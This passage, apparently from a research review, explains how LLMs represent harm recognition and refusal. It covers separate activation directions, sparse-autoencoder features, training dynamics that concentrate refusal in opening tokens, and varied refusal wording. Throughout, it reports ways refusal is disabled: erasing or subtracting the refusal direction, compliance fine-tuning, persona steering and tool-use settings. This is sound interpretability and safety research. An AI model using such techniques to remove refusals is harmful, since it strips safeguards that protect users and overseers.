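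Developers can also put that link into pretraining on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding safety reflections to the pretraining text lowered the success rate of jailbreaks against base models, before any fine-tuning, from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in another version. A base model trained on such text may already connect a harmfulness feature to safer behavior, so safety training could have less to add than it would in other base models.

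## Are recognizing harm and refusing separate steps?

Refusal may take two steps. A signal that the request is harmful appears in the model's activations, and a later mechanism turns this signal into a refusal. If the link between the two steps is narrow, a small change to the weights could break it and leave the harm signal in place.

On this account, a model can recognize harm without refusing, and it can refuse a request that it doesn't recognize as harmful. Strengthening the harm signal should make refusal more likely, but changing the refusal signal should not change the harm signal.

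### Two signals at two positions

Chat models receive each request inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's words to mark where the reply begins. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last template token. It used the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

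Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so typical examples can't show whether a signal follows harm or refusal. The researchers therefore looked at the exceptions: harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Llama 3, for example, refused a question about "strangle" options, which are an investment strategy. For each activation $h$, they calculated

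$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}),$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation for that group at the same position. A positive score means that $h$ is closer to the refused harmful requests.

At the end of the request, harmful requests the models had answered mostly scored above zero, and harmless requests they had refused mostly scored below zero, so the activations there grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last template token, the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the models had refused.

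Leaving out the template tokens also reduced refusals of harmful requests, from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2. Both models still refused most of these requests, so refusal can't depend entirely on the template.

Zhao and colleagues then used differences between average activations to find a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. This is weaker evidence for separate steps than it seems, because both directions come mainly from comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones. The two comparisons differ mostly in token position, and activations at a template token can differ from those at an ordinary word for many reasons.

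In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. We would expect these results if recognizing harm and refusing were separate steps, but also under the simpler explanation that both directions carry the same signal.

### The reply-inversion task

To separate these explanations, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about it, such as whether it could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Normally, a stronger harm signal and a stronger refusal signal both produce a refusal. With the added question, a stronger harm signal should produce "Certainly", the correct answer for a harmful request, while a stronger refusal signal should produce "No", the word closer to a refusal. The table gives the results for Qwen2.

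| Request | Usual answer | Change to the activations | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Harmfulness direction added | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | Refusal direction added | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | No | Refusal direction subtracted | Shifts toward "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Harmfulness direction subtracted | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Refusal direction subtracted | Stays "Certainly" |

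If the refusal direction carried the harm signal, adding it to a harmless request should have changed the answer to "Certainly", as adding the harmfulness direction did. The third row is even harder to explain with a single signal, because the answers moved toward "Certainly" when making a harmless request seem less harmful should have left them at "No". The refusal direction seems to control whether the model agrees or declines, whatever the question. Because the researchers changed the activations directly, the results show each direction's effects, not just its correlations.

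However, the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they applied it to every input token, including the template tokens just before the answer. A change that close to the answer could push the model toward "Yes" or "No" without affecting its assessment of the request. But the lack of effect at the earlier tokens suggests that the refusal direction carries little information about harm. Zhao and colleagues found similar results in Llama 3 with a differently worded question.

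### From many harm signals to a common refusal signal

The harm signal seems to vary more between kinds of harm than the refusal signal does. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the average for refusal directions was 0.89. When Zhao and colleagues used the inversion task to make requests involving hate, harassment and violence seem harmless, the harmfulness directions for that category and for adult content worked on all of them, but the direction for political campaigning worked on only 32%.

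Different kinds of harm can therefore have partly different signals that converge before the model refuses. Refusal would then be easier to disable than recognition, because one change after that point could affect refusals for every kind of harm.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested whether harm signals cause refusal signals. They decomposed the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B into features and looked for those that affected refusal of seven kinds of harmful request. They classified the features common to all seven kinds as refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama). They classified the others as harm features because these seemed to represent particular subjects, such as violence or drugs.

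The researchers then suppressed the harm features and measured how much the refusal features weakened at the end of the prompt:

$$\text{suppression rate} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}},$$

where $A$ is the activation of the refusal features. The rate was 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama. Suppressing random features gave only 0.05 and 0.19, even though the random sets were 100 times as large.

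In another experiment, the researchers suppressed the harm features in Llama while holding the refusal features at their original values, and the model still refused. The harm features therefore seem to act mainly through the refusal features. In Gemma, the harm features had more effect on their own, so some information about harm may affect refusal by another route.

About half of the refusal signal remained in both models. Some of it may have come from harm features that the search missed, since Yeo and colleagues kept only a small number. They also considered only features similar to the refusal direction, which probably excluded some that represent harm but have little to do with refusal. Their labels depend on whether a feature mattered for every subject, so a general harmfulness feature would count as a refusal feature.

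If recognizing harm leads to refusal only through a narrow link, strengthening recognition shouldn't restore refusal once that link is gone. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that without the attention heads that carry the refusal signal, even a very large increase along the recognition direction produced no refusals.

### Does refusal happen in one pass?

A transformer runs through all its layers once for each token it writes. In the simplest version of the two-step account, both steps happen in a single pass at the end of the prompt, with the middle layers detecting harm and the later layers turning that signal into the first word of a refusal.

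*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports a more drawn-out process in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many specialized subnetworks. Kompella and Mahajan added the model's harm direction to the activations at layer 10 in a single pass, then estimated from each later layer how likely a refusal token was.

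| Layer | Change in log-probability of a refusal token |
|---|---|
| 10 | +1.70 |
| 12 | +1.62 |
| 14 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −1.31 |

An increase of 1.70 makes a token about 5.5 times as likely. By these figures, the effect was nearly intact after two layers, about a third of its original size after four, and gone at the output. Kompella and Mahajan describe it as fading faster, within about two layers.

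They then added the same direction again at every token the model generated. The model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (95% interval: 50% to 78%) and 4% of harmless requests. With a random direction of the same size, it refused only about 13% of the harmful requests.

In this model, the harm signal seems to affect refusal gradually, as the model writes its reasoning. If the signal gave each token a 1% chance of turning the reasoning toward refusal, about 87% of replies would turn within 200 tokens, even though the effect at any one token would be hard to detect.

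The two experiments measured different outcomes, which weakens the contrast between them. In the single-pass test, the log-probability of a refusal token at the output was −38.4 before any change, a probability of about 2 in 100 quadrillion, perhaps because reasoning models write their reasoning first. The test doesn't show that a model that answers immediately needs repeated signals too. Kompella and Mahajan checked other findings in a second model, but it wasn't running as a reasoning model, so their evidence about generation comes only from Sarvam.

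Even if refusal is a gradual process, every step may depend on the same direction. In that case, erasing that direction at all positions, as Arditi and colleagues did, interrupts every step.

The study also includes a natural case of recognition without refusal. At layer 11, Sarvam's harm directions for English and for the Indian languages had an average similarity of 0.90, but the model refused harmful requests less reliably in the Indian languages. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap isn't a failure to detect harm. However, the harm signal was weaker in those languages, with a strength of 22 to 25 compared with 37.4 in English, and this may be part of the reason the model refused less reliably.

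### Do refusals for different reasons share a mechanism?

Models also refuse requests because they lack the necessary knowledge. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared these refusals with safety refusals using 213 sets of four prompts. In each set, one prompt asked about something fictional or unknowable, another asked for something unsafe, and two closely matched prompts called for normal answers. They tested three chat models and versions of them further trained in both kinds of refusal.

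For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the average activation on the answerable prompts from the average on the prompts the models refused. The two directions had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest. By this measure, the two kinds have a lot in common.

The paper also reports that 92% to 95% of the length of each direction lay along a common direction halfway between them. This isn't additional evidence. For two directions with cosine similarity $c$, that share is always

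$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}},$$

so two completely unrelated directions would still score 71%.

A transfer test showed that the overlap is uneven. Classifiers trained to detect safety refusals were 80% to 86% accurate at detecting knowledge refusals, but those trained on knowledge refusals were only 58% to 63% accurate at detecting safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds separated clearly only in the final layers, where knowledge refusals became associated with words about availability and safety refusals with words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues therefore propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

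Their prompts may exaggerate the overlap because the knowledge and safety prompts share topics such as personal data and cybersecurity. A request for a fictional person's phone number, for example, may also activate signals related to privacy. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used less closely matched prompts and found that some pairs of refusal directions had almost no similarity.

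The two kinds seem to share the decision to refuse, but not the recognition before it. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) studied mathematics and coding questions that have no possible answer. Across 11 models, the direction for recognizing such questions had a similarity of only 0.087 with the safety-refusal direction. The models rarely used refusal language for these questions, even when their activations showed that the question was invalid. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes a similar case in the Yi model, whose activations distinguish politically sensitive content although the model doesn't censor it. The paper cautions that its division into detection, routing and output is a way of describing results that other internal arrangements could also produce.

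Changing a model's persona can also block a refusal after the model has computed it. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026), pushing Llama 3.1 8B toward a compliant persona lowered refusals from 97.4% to 1.6% by acting in the late layers, though more than half of the outputs were degenerate.

### What remains when refusal is lost?

If a model still recognizes harm after an edit stops it from refusing, the edit has removed the refusal but left the recognition intact. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training models to comply with harmful requests. The models then complied with harmful requests they had not been trained on, but the harm signal at the end of those requests hardly changed. A refusal direction also survived, since adding it to activations on harmless requests still made the models refuse. The training evidently deleted neither signal, but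 it may have weakened the connection between them or made the refusal signal too small to have an effect.

The harm signal isn't always present when an unaltered model answers a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from this signal and tested it on harmful requests that each model had answered. It flagged 93.9% of them in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. Llama 3 and Qwen2 may have answered many of these requests because they didn't recognize the harm, although the detector could also have missed signals that were there. Some jailbreaks based on persuasion also reduced the harm signal, while other types of jailbreak mostly reduced the refusal signal.

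Separating harmful from harmless prompts also takes only modest understanding. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested the broader ability to make moral judgments. Erasing the refusal direction in OLMo 3 7B lowered its refusal rate from 25% to 0%, while its score for moral judgments barely changed (0.73 versus 0.75). This is a limited test of refusal because the starting rate was low, but it shows that the model could stop refusing and still judge right and wrong about as well.

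Refusal can also fall sharply without any change to the weights. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same harmful requests in conversation and in a setting where the models could act through software tools. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94.1% of the requests in conversation but 9.6% when told to use the tools. Gemma 4 12B's refusal rate fell much less, from 93.5% to 78.0%. Information about harm was easy to read from the activations in both settings, but the models needed a considerably stronger harm signal before they refused to use a tool.

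The two settings also differed in the first step, recognizing harm. In all seven models where the researchers tested individual neurons, the harm signal depended on partly different neurons in the two settings. So a request's harmfulness can remain readable even when the model computes it differently.

### When the two directions overlap

The evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps is less clear when the harm and refusal directions are correlated, and the usual way of finding a refusal direction tends to make them correlated.

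| Request | Harm | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful, answered | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless, refused | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless, answered | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the average for answered harmless requests from the average for refused harmful ones gives (1, 1), which mixes the harm and refusal signals. Erasing this direction from a refused harmful request leaves (0, 0), so both signals disappear. Subtracting the average for answered harmful requests instead gives (0, 1), and erasing that direction leaves the harm signal intact.

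The direction that weakened Falcon-Mamba's refusals when erased may be an example of this mixing. Bosco and Srinivasan describe it as a harm direction that triggers refusal, and amplifying it lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 98.0% to 5.0%. But a difference of averages could have picked up both harm recognition and refusal, and the experiment doesn't show whether other parts of the network still recognized harm after the direction was erased.

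The overlap also depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B diverged most in the late layers. An edit there could change refusal with little effect on recognition, while an edit at an earlier layer might change both. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found only weak similarity between harmfulness and refusal-related directions in longer conversations, where the harm signal remained easier to detect than the refusal signal.

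Reblitz-Richardson found another kind of overlap, in which moral content influences refusal to a degree that varies between models. In OLMo 3, refusal responded mainly to a narrow harm signal, and about three-quarters of what influenced it lay outside the directions that represent moral content. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal drew on moral content more broadly. Removing refusal from Llama wouldn't necessarily remove the moral content, though, because the influence runs from recognition to refusal.

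Zhao and colleagues found that the harm and refusal signals usually rise together, and they present their result as an existence proof for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A more direct test would be to erase the refusal direction at every position and then ask the model whether each request is harmful. Their inversion task comes close to this test, since Qwen2 still answered "Certainly" for harmful requests after they subtracted the refusal direction.

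## Why would training settle on such a narrow mechanism?

Safety training scores only the words of a reply, so it doesn't require a narrow link between recognizing harm and refusing. Many other internal arrangements would score equally well, including some with several independent routes to refusal. Proposed explanations for the narrow link start from the fact that the model chooses between only two broad outcomes, and that the refusals it learns from tend to begin with the same few words.

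### A choice between two outcomes

Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, adapt the superficial alignment hypothesis to safety. They propose that when a model can already fulfill harmful requests, safety training teaches it a binary classification (fulfill or refuse) and a simple refusal with a few standard wordings. General alignment is harder because it must satisfy varied human preferences about what a good answer looks like.

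A choice between two opening words always depends on a single direction at the very end of the network. To predict the next token, the model gives each candidate $k$ a score of $w_k \cdot h + b_k$, where $h$ is the final activation, $w_k$ is a vector belonging to that token and $b_k$ is a constant. The probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. If a refusal begins with "I" and a compliant answer with "Sure", then

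$$\log \frac{p(\text{I})}{p(\text{Sure})} = (w_{\text{I}} - w_{\text{Sure}}) \cdot h + (b_{\text{I}} - b_{\text{Sure}}).$$

The choice between "I" and "Sure" depends only on how far $h$ lies along $w_{\text{I}} - w_{\text{Sure}}$, so all the detail the model has about a request reduces to one number at this point. But like shallow alignment, this doesn't explain why different kinds of harm would share a direction earlier in the network.

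The decision also seems easy. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) trained simple classifiers on each attention head, some to tell safe answers from unsafe ones and others to tell true answers from false ones in reasoning tasks. The safety task was much easier. Disabling the heads that mattered most for reasoning left accuracy on the safety task close to 100% in every layer. The paper concludes that refusals don't depend on reasoning, although this experiment measured how well classifiers could separate answers, not how often the model refused.

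Training may settle on an easy signal if one is available. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues that a highly predictable target, such as a stock refusal, steers gradient updates toward simple cues like the word "exploit", which is common in harmful prompts but also appears in harmless ones. The loss (the error that training reduces) then falls quickly, before the model has learned to judge the meaning of the whole request. The paper supports this with a heuristic analysis of a simplified model, so the explanation is plausible rather than demonstrated.

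Li and Kim's evidence is mixed. They compared a model's internal state after a harmful request alone with its state after the same request plus the start of either a refusal or a harmful answer. In safety-trained models, the state after the request alone was closer to the refusal state, and in models without safety training it was closer to the harmful-answer state. This fits a two-way choice, but a model with ten separate routes to refusal would probably give the same result.

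They also disabled individual units (input channels and output neurons) and found that 1.3% to 1.4% of them mattered for safety but not for general usefulness. In another experiment, they fine-tuned only the 20% of units in LLaMA 7B that seemed to do nothing, and reported that this was enough to align the model. If spare units can learn the task, the task doesn't determine where in the network refusal ends up.

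Ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to develop backup routes to refusal, though a binary task doesn't rule them out. The usual loss for a target token with probability $p$ is $-\log p$, and the pressure to raise that token's score is $1 - p$. Suppose a model begins a refusal with probability 0.3, so the pressure is 0.7. Once one internal route has raised the probability to 0.99, the pressure is 0.01, and a backup route gets one-seventieth of the original pressure. In practice, gradient descent strengthens several routes at once, but the ones that grow fastest raise the probability and leave little pressure to strengthen the rest.

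This would explain why Coalson and Hong got working backup mechanisms for refusal when they kept training a model with its earlier refusal directions erased. Each erasure raised the loss again, so the model had to learn another way to refuse.

### The cost of changing a model's replies

Some training methods also favor small changes explicitly, by comparing the model with its earlier self. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, analyze direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference optimization. For a prompt $x$ with a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $a$, its loss is

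$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(r \mid x)}{p_0(r \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p_0(a \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is the same function as in a linear probe, and $\beta$ sets how much a given change counts.

The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the loss depends only on their total. Making the first token of a refusal 1,024 times as likely lowers the loss as much as making each of ten tokens twice as likely. Training can therefore lower the loss by changing only the model's prediction at one position.

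Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for the KL divergence between the new model's replies and the old model's. Suppose the old model refuses a harmful request 30% of the time, and the first token of its reply determines whether it refuses. The smallest change that makes it always refuse, as measured by this divergence, is to raise the total probability of the refusing first tokens to 1, keep their relative frequencies and leave the rest of each reply alone. The divergence is then $\ln(1/0.3)$, or about 1.20. Any change to how the refusals continue would increase it.

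This is a reason to expect refusal to be concentrated in a few token positions, but it is weak evidence about the weights, because the penalty measures only changes in the model's output.

The penalty also can't be the main cause in every model. Supervised fine-tuning normally has no such penalty, yet in OLMo 3 that stage alone eliminated most unsafe answers. If supervised fine-tuning also makes small changes, a more likely reason is that it starts from the base model's weights and there is little left to correct once the loss is low.

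### Why the first tokens get most of the training signal

In *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, Li and Kim (2025) attribute superficial safety to the assumption that a model will learn the safety decision implicitly. Ordinary safety training gives the model a series of target words, with no separate target for that decision. How much the model learns from each word depends on how well it can already predict that word.

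Lyu and colleagues build their explanation on this point. Once a reply has begun "I cannot help with", the base model can already predict much of the rest, so the later words have little to teach. They call the tendency to continue a reply in the way it began autoregressive consistency. In its formal version, for every harmful prompt $x$ and reply $y$ in the training data, and for any small number $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which

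$$p_0(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t) > 1 - \epsilon.$$

The base model is thus almost certain of every later token, whether the reply is a refusal or a harmful answer.

The effect on training follows from the gradient. Let $p$ be the list of probabilities that the model gives to all tokens, and let $e_y$ be a list with a 1 for the correct token and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of the loss with respect to the token scores is

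$$p - e_y.$$

If the correct token has probability $1 - \epsilon$, the length of this vector is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$. A late token with a probability of 0.99 contributes at most 0.014, while an opening token with a probability of 0.05 contributes at least 0.95. Lyu and colleagues prove a looser bound for the weights, $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$, where $C$ limits how strongly the scores respond to the weights. This bound also approaches zero as the base model becomes more certain of the correct token.

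The same weights produce the predictions at every position, so an update driven by the first token can affect the fiftieth even if the gradients at late positions are small. The theorem covers such updates too. When one token at a late position has a probability near 1, a modest change in the scores barely alters the probabilities, whatever caused the change. Lyu and colleagues show that this protection weakens slightly with each training step but lasts for a fixed number of steps, in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

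The proof requires smaller steps the longer training lasts, which limits the total distance the weights can move. It also assumes that training succeeds at the early positions. So the theorem shows that late predictions change little under these conditions, but it doesn't prove that such limited movement is enough to teach refusal.

Lyu and colleagues tested how well real models meet their main assumption, using the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and 256 harmful instructions, each paired with one refusal and one harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then leveled off at around 0.5. They call this a "soft" version of their assumption, because there are usually several good ways to continue a text, so 0.5 is high for one exact word.

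At 0.5, however, the theorem gives no useful limit. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound is $2C$, but the gradient with respect to the scores can never be longer than $\sqrt{2}$, whatever the model predicts. In a choice between two tokens, the probabilities are also most sensitive to a change in the scores at 0.5. An average of 0.5 could combine many near-certain tokens with many uncertain ones, but the uncertain ones would still carry a training signal.

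The number of late tokens also matters. In a 100-token refusal, perhaps five tokens start the refusal and 95 continue it. If each late token contributed only 0.014 and all pushed in the same direction, they would add up to about 1.3, more than a single opening token might contribute.

The explanation can survive in a weaker form, because the late gradients need not push the same way. If many training replies reach the same point and continue in different ways, with frequencies $q$, the average gradient there is

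$$p - q.$$

The average push from training on the next-word probabilities is zero when the base model's probabilities match the word frequencies in the training data, even if no single word is predictable. Suppose half the refusals continue with "that" and half with "this", and the base model gives each a probability of 0.5. The two sets of examples push the model in opposite directions, and the pushes cancel out. At the first token, however, the base model may give probability to both refusals and answers while the training data contain only refusals, so the pushes add up.

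On this reading, training concentrates on the first tokens because the base model's predictions differ most from the data there. Qi and colleagues found that a refusal phrase can make a base model about as safe as a chat model, which supports this. They describe promoting such phrases as a local optimum, a solution that small changes don't improve. But Lyu and colleagues measured probabilities, and didn't report how the gradients at different positions add up over a training set.

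### Nothing to learn, or learning cut short?

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, offer a competing explanation. They agree that later tokens get a weaker training signal, but they think the model still has something to learn there. On their account, the gradient weakens with position because later tokens depend on a longer context, while early tokens influence every prediction that follows. Safety training therefore ends before it has finished changing the later part of a reply.

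This mechanism is hard to reconcile with how these models usually learn. During supervised fine-tuning, the model receives the correct earlier tokens and a direct error signal at every position. That signal passes through the same number of layers at the fiftieth token as at the first. Early activations also receive gradients from later predictions, because later tokens attend to them, but this alone doesn't make the later predictions harder to train.

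Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position, but their results are mostly about the models' predictions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the chat and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 later on. Both explanations predict such a decline.

They also counted "base-favored" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. There were about 45 in harmful contexts and 30 in harmless ones at the first three positions, and about 35 and 25 from the fifteenth position on. They interpret these tokens as signs of unfinished learning.

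The counts don't clearly show this. Probabilities must add up to 1, so whenever training makes some tokens more likely, others become less likely and count as base-favored. Most of the common base-favored tokens were punctuation, formatting and ordinary words. The counts were highest at the start of the reply, where safety training has its largest effect. Bach and colleagues attribute these high counts to competition between the two models' preferences. The comparison also paired the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some differences may have nothing to do with safety.

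Another of their experiments supports the account better. As the chat model wrote, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favored more, in proportion to the difference between the two models. This exaggerated the changes made by post-training. When a reply already contained the first four tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model normally continued the answer 47.5% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time with this adjustment. Its predictions after those four tokens must therefore have kept some preference for safety that was too weak to change the reply. The fifth token is still early, though, and once the model returns to a refusal there, later positions need little further adjustment.

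The two accounts lead to different predictions about a training reply that starts out harmful and then switches to a refusal. If position itself weakens learning, the model should have difficulty learning a switch that comes late. If predictability matters instead, the model should learn a lot from the switch, because the base model assigns it a low probability. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to refuse after 50 tokens of a harmful answer, and it learned to do so in most cases. This favors their explanation, which is based on predictability.

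### How repeated openings could create one direction

Concentration at the first tokens only partly explains why refusal is concentrated in one direction. Labunets argues that if nearly all the refusals in the training data begin with the same wording, each harmful prompt pushes the model's activations in nearly the same direction.

Take the loss on the first token only. Let $r$ be the first token of the refusal, and let $W$ be the matrix whose columns are the token vectors $w_k$. The gradient with respect to the final activation is

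$$g = W(p - e_r) = -w_r + Wp.$$

Training moves against the gradient, toward the vector for the desired token and away from $Wp$, the average of the token vectors weighted by the model's current predictions. When every refusal begins with "I", the gradient's $-w_{\text{I}}$ term is the same for prompts about fraud and weapons. If the model's predictions for the two prompts are also similar, the gradients are nearly the same.

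A simplified case shows what this means for the weights. Suppose a reply can begin only with "I" or "Sure", and the untrained model gives each a probability of 0.5. The gradient is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(w_{\text{I}} - w_{\text{Sure}})$ for a harmful prompt and exactly the opposite for a harmless one. Consider a matrix that writes directly to the final activation. An input $z$ adds $-g z^\top$ to its update, multiplied by the learning rate. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the first training step changes the matrix by

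$$\Delta W_{\text{out}} \propto (w_{\text{I}} - w_{\text{Sure}})(\bar z_{\text{harmful}} - \bar z_{\text{harmless}})^\top,$$

where the bars denote averages. This has rank one, however many prompts there are. The update responds to the difference between the average harmful and harmless inputs, the same kind of difference that researchers use to find a refusal direction, and its output pushes toward the refusing word.

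Real training adds further directions to the update because answers to harmless requests begin with many different words, later tokens contribute their own gradients, and the inputs change as training goes on. This is one way an update could have nearly full rank while a few directions account for much of its size.

To measure how repetitive the openings are, Labunets arranges them in a matrix $E$ with one row per training example. Each row has a 1 in the column for the refusal's first token and 0s elsewhere. If $N$ is the number of examples and $c_k$ is the number that begin with token $k$, the stable rank is

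$$\text{srank}(E) = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k},$$

where $f_k = c_k/N$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$. The proof is short. The matrix has $N$ entries equal to 1, so its squared Frobenius norm is $N$. Its columns don't overlap, because a refusal has only one first token, so $E^\top E$ is a diagonal matrix of the counts. The largest count is therefore the square of the spectral norm.

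| First tokens of 80 refusals | Rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 1 |
| 60 identical, the other 20 all different | 21 | 1.33 |
| 16 different tokens, 5 refusals each | 16 | 16 |

The second row has the highest rank but a stable rank close to 1, because stable rank here depends only on the share of the most common opening. Adding a few unusual refusals to a dataset where most begin with "I" would hardly change the result.

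The lemma describes the targets, and the gradient also depends on what the model predicts. Suppose the model is already certain that a refusal will begin with "I", and the training data contain $m$ other openings in equal numbers. If all the token vectors have the same length and are perpendicular to one another, each gradient is $w_{\text{I}} - w_r$, and every example shares the first term. The stable rank of the gradients is then

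$$\frac{2m}{m+1},$$

or about 1.88 for 16 openings, and it can never reach 2. Varied openings would thus do less to spread out the last-layer gradient in a model that has already learned a standard one. In Labunets's experiments on an already trained model, the stable rank of the last-layer gradients did level off quickly as he added openings.

The gradient also has to pass back from the last layer to the middle layers, where refusal directions usually work best. If a layer multiplied every example's gradient by the same matrix, with a condition number of $\kappa$ (its largest stretch divided by its smallest), the stable rank could change by at most a factor of $\kappa^2$ at that layer. For $\kappa = 10$, that is a factor of 100, so the theory alone doesn't determine how much of the pattern survives. Real layers also transform each prompt's gradient differently.

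Labunets paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals that used from 1 to 16 different openings, and computed the gradients without training the model. In the layers he measured, more openings generally gave the gradients a higher stable rank, meaning they were less concentrated. In all nine settings, the stable rank at layer 7 was 1.9 to 2.5 times that at layer 15, the last layer measured. The gradients therefore became less concentrated as they propagated back through the model, but the difference between repetitive and varied openings remained.

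### Do the updates match the refusal direction?

Labunets then tested whether first-token training moves activations along the refusal direction of OLMo 2 1B, the instruction-following model whose earlier checkpoints he had compared. For each of 60 prompts, he made one very small training step on the first token of a reply, recorded how the activations changed, and restored the original weights. He compared these changes with the refusal residuals, where a residual is the activation on a harmful prompt minus the average activation on harmless prompts.

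Training toward a refusal moved the average activation along the refusal direction, while training toward a harmful answer or random English words moved it the opposite way. The changes and the residuals had similar stable ranks, around 1 to 3 out of a maximum of 60.

The directions matched only in part. At layer 7, the main direction of the changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. That is well above the 0.02 or so typical of two random directions in this model's 2,048 dimensions, but it means that only about 31% of the squared length of one direction lies along the other. The smaller directions matched less clearly. At the last layer, they overlapped more for refusals than for the other replies, while at layer 7 the overlap depended more on the dataset than on the kind of reply.

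This is weaker evidence about the direction's origin than it seems, because the model had already learned to refuse. A training step that makes refusal more likely would probably use the existing direction, however that direction first arose. A stronger test would be to measure the updates in the base model and check whether they predict the direction that appears after safety training.

The low stable ranks may not be specific to refusal either. Labunets computed them without subtracting the average from each set of changes or residuals. If 60 vectors share a large common component, their stable rank is close to 1 whatever that component represents. Two sets of harmless prompts on clearly different subjects could give a similar result.

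### Training with varied openings

In the most direct test, Labunets varied the openings of the refusals during training. He paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals, so the model had to learn to refuse questions on a subject it normally answers. He fine-tuned separate copies of OLMo 2 1B on refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, used about equally often. With 16 openings across 40 examples, each opening appears at most three times, so the stable rank of the targets is 40/3, or about 13.3.

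Copies that refuse at different rates would be hard to compare, so he used each copy's first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more refusal openings had residuals with a higher stable rank, especially in the middle and late layers, and erasing a single refusal direction stopped fewer of their refusals. Repetitive wording can therefore affect how much refusal depends on one direction, at least in this setting.

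The result has another possible explanation. The copies started from a model that already had a refusal direction, and the model's usual openings accompanied that direction and may have helped shape it. Learning to refuse chemistry questions in one standard way may have extended the direction to a new subject, while unusual openings may have required the model to learn something new. The experiment would then show when a model reuses its refusal direction, but not why it had one.

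A related test without fine-tuning gave a similar result but was less controlled. Labunets chose sets of 80 harmful prompts whose refusals in the dataset had between 1 and 16 different openings. For sets with more openings, the stable rank was higher and erasing one direction reduced refusal slightly less. But the prompts differed from set to set, so their subjects may have varied along with the openings. The model's own refusals to these prompts were also much less varied than those in the dataset.

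All of this comes from a single-author preprint about one model with 1 billion parameters, so it can't yet explain the same pattern in 13 models of up to 72 billion parameters. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning but not preference optimization or reinforcement learning. Labunets also tested each direction on the same prompts he used to find it, and he didn't test whether erasing several directions would stop the refusals that remained after erasing one. A higher stable rank might only mean that an edit has to remove a few more directions.

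The samples are also small. When he followed two of the copies throughout training, erasing one direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16, a difference of seven refusals on 40 questions.

In both copies, erasing the direction had its largest effect during a short period of training and then mattered less as training continued, even though the refusals' openings stayed the same. The released OLMo 2 checkpoints showed the opposite trend. So something besides the wording of the refusals must also affect how much refusal depends on one direction.

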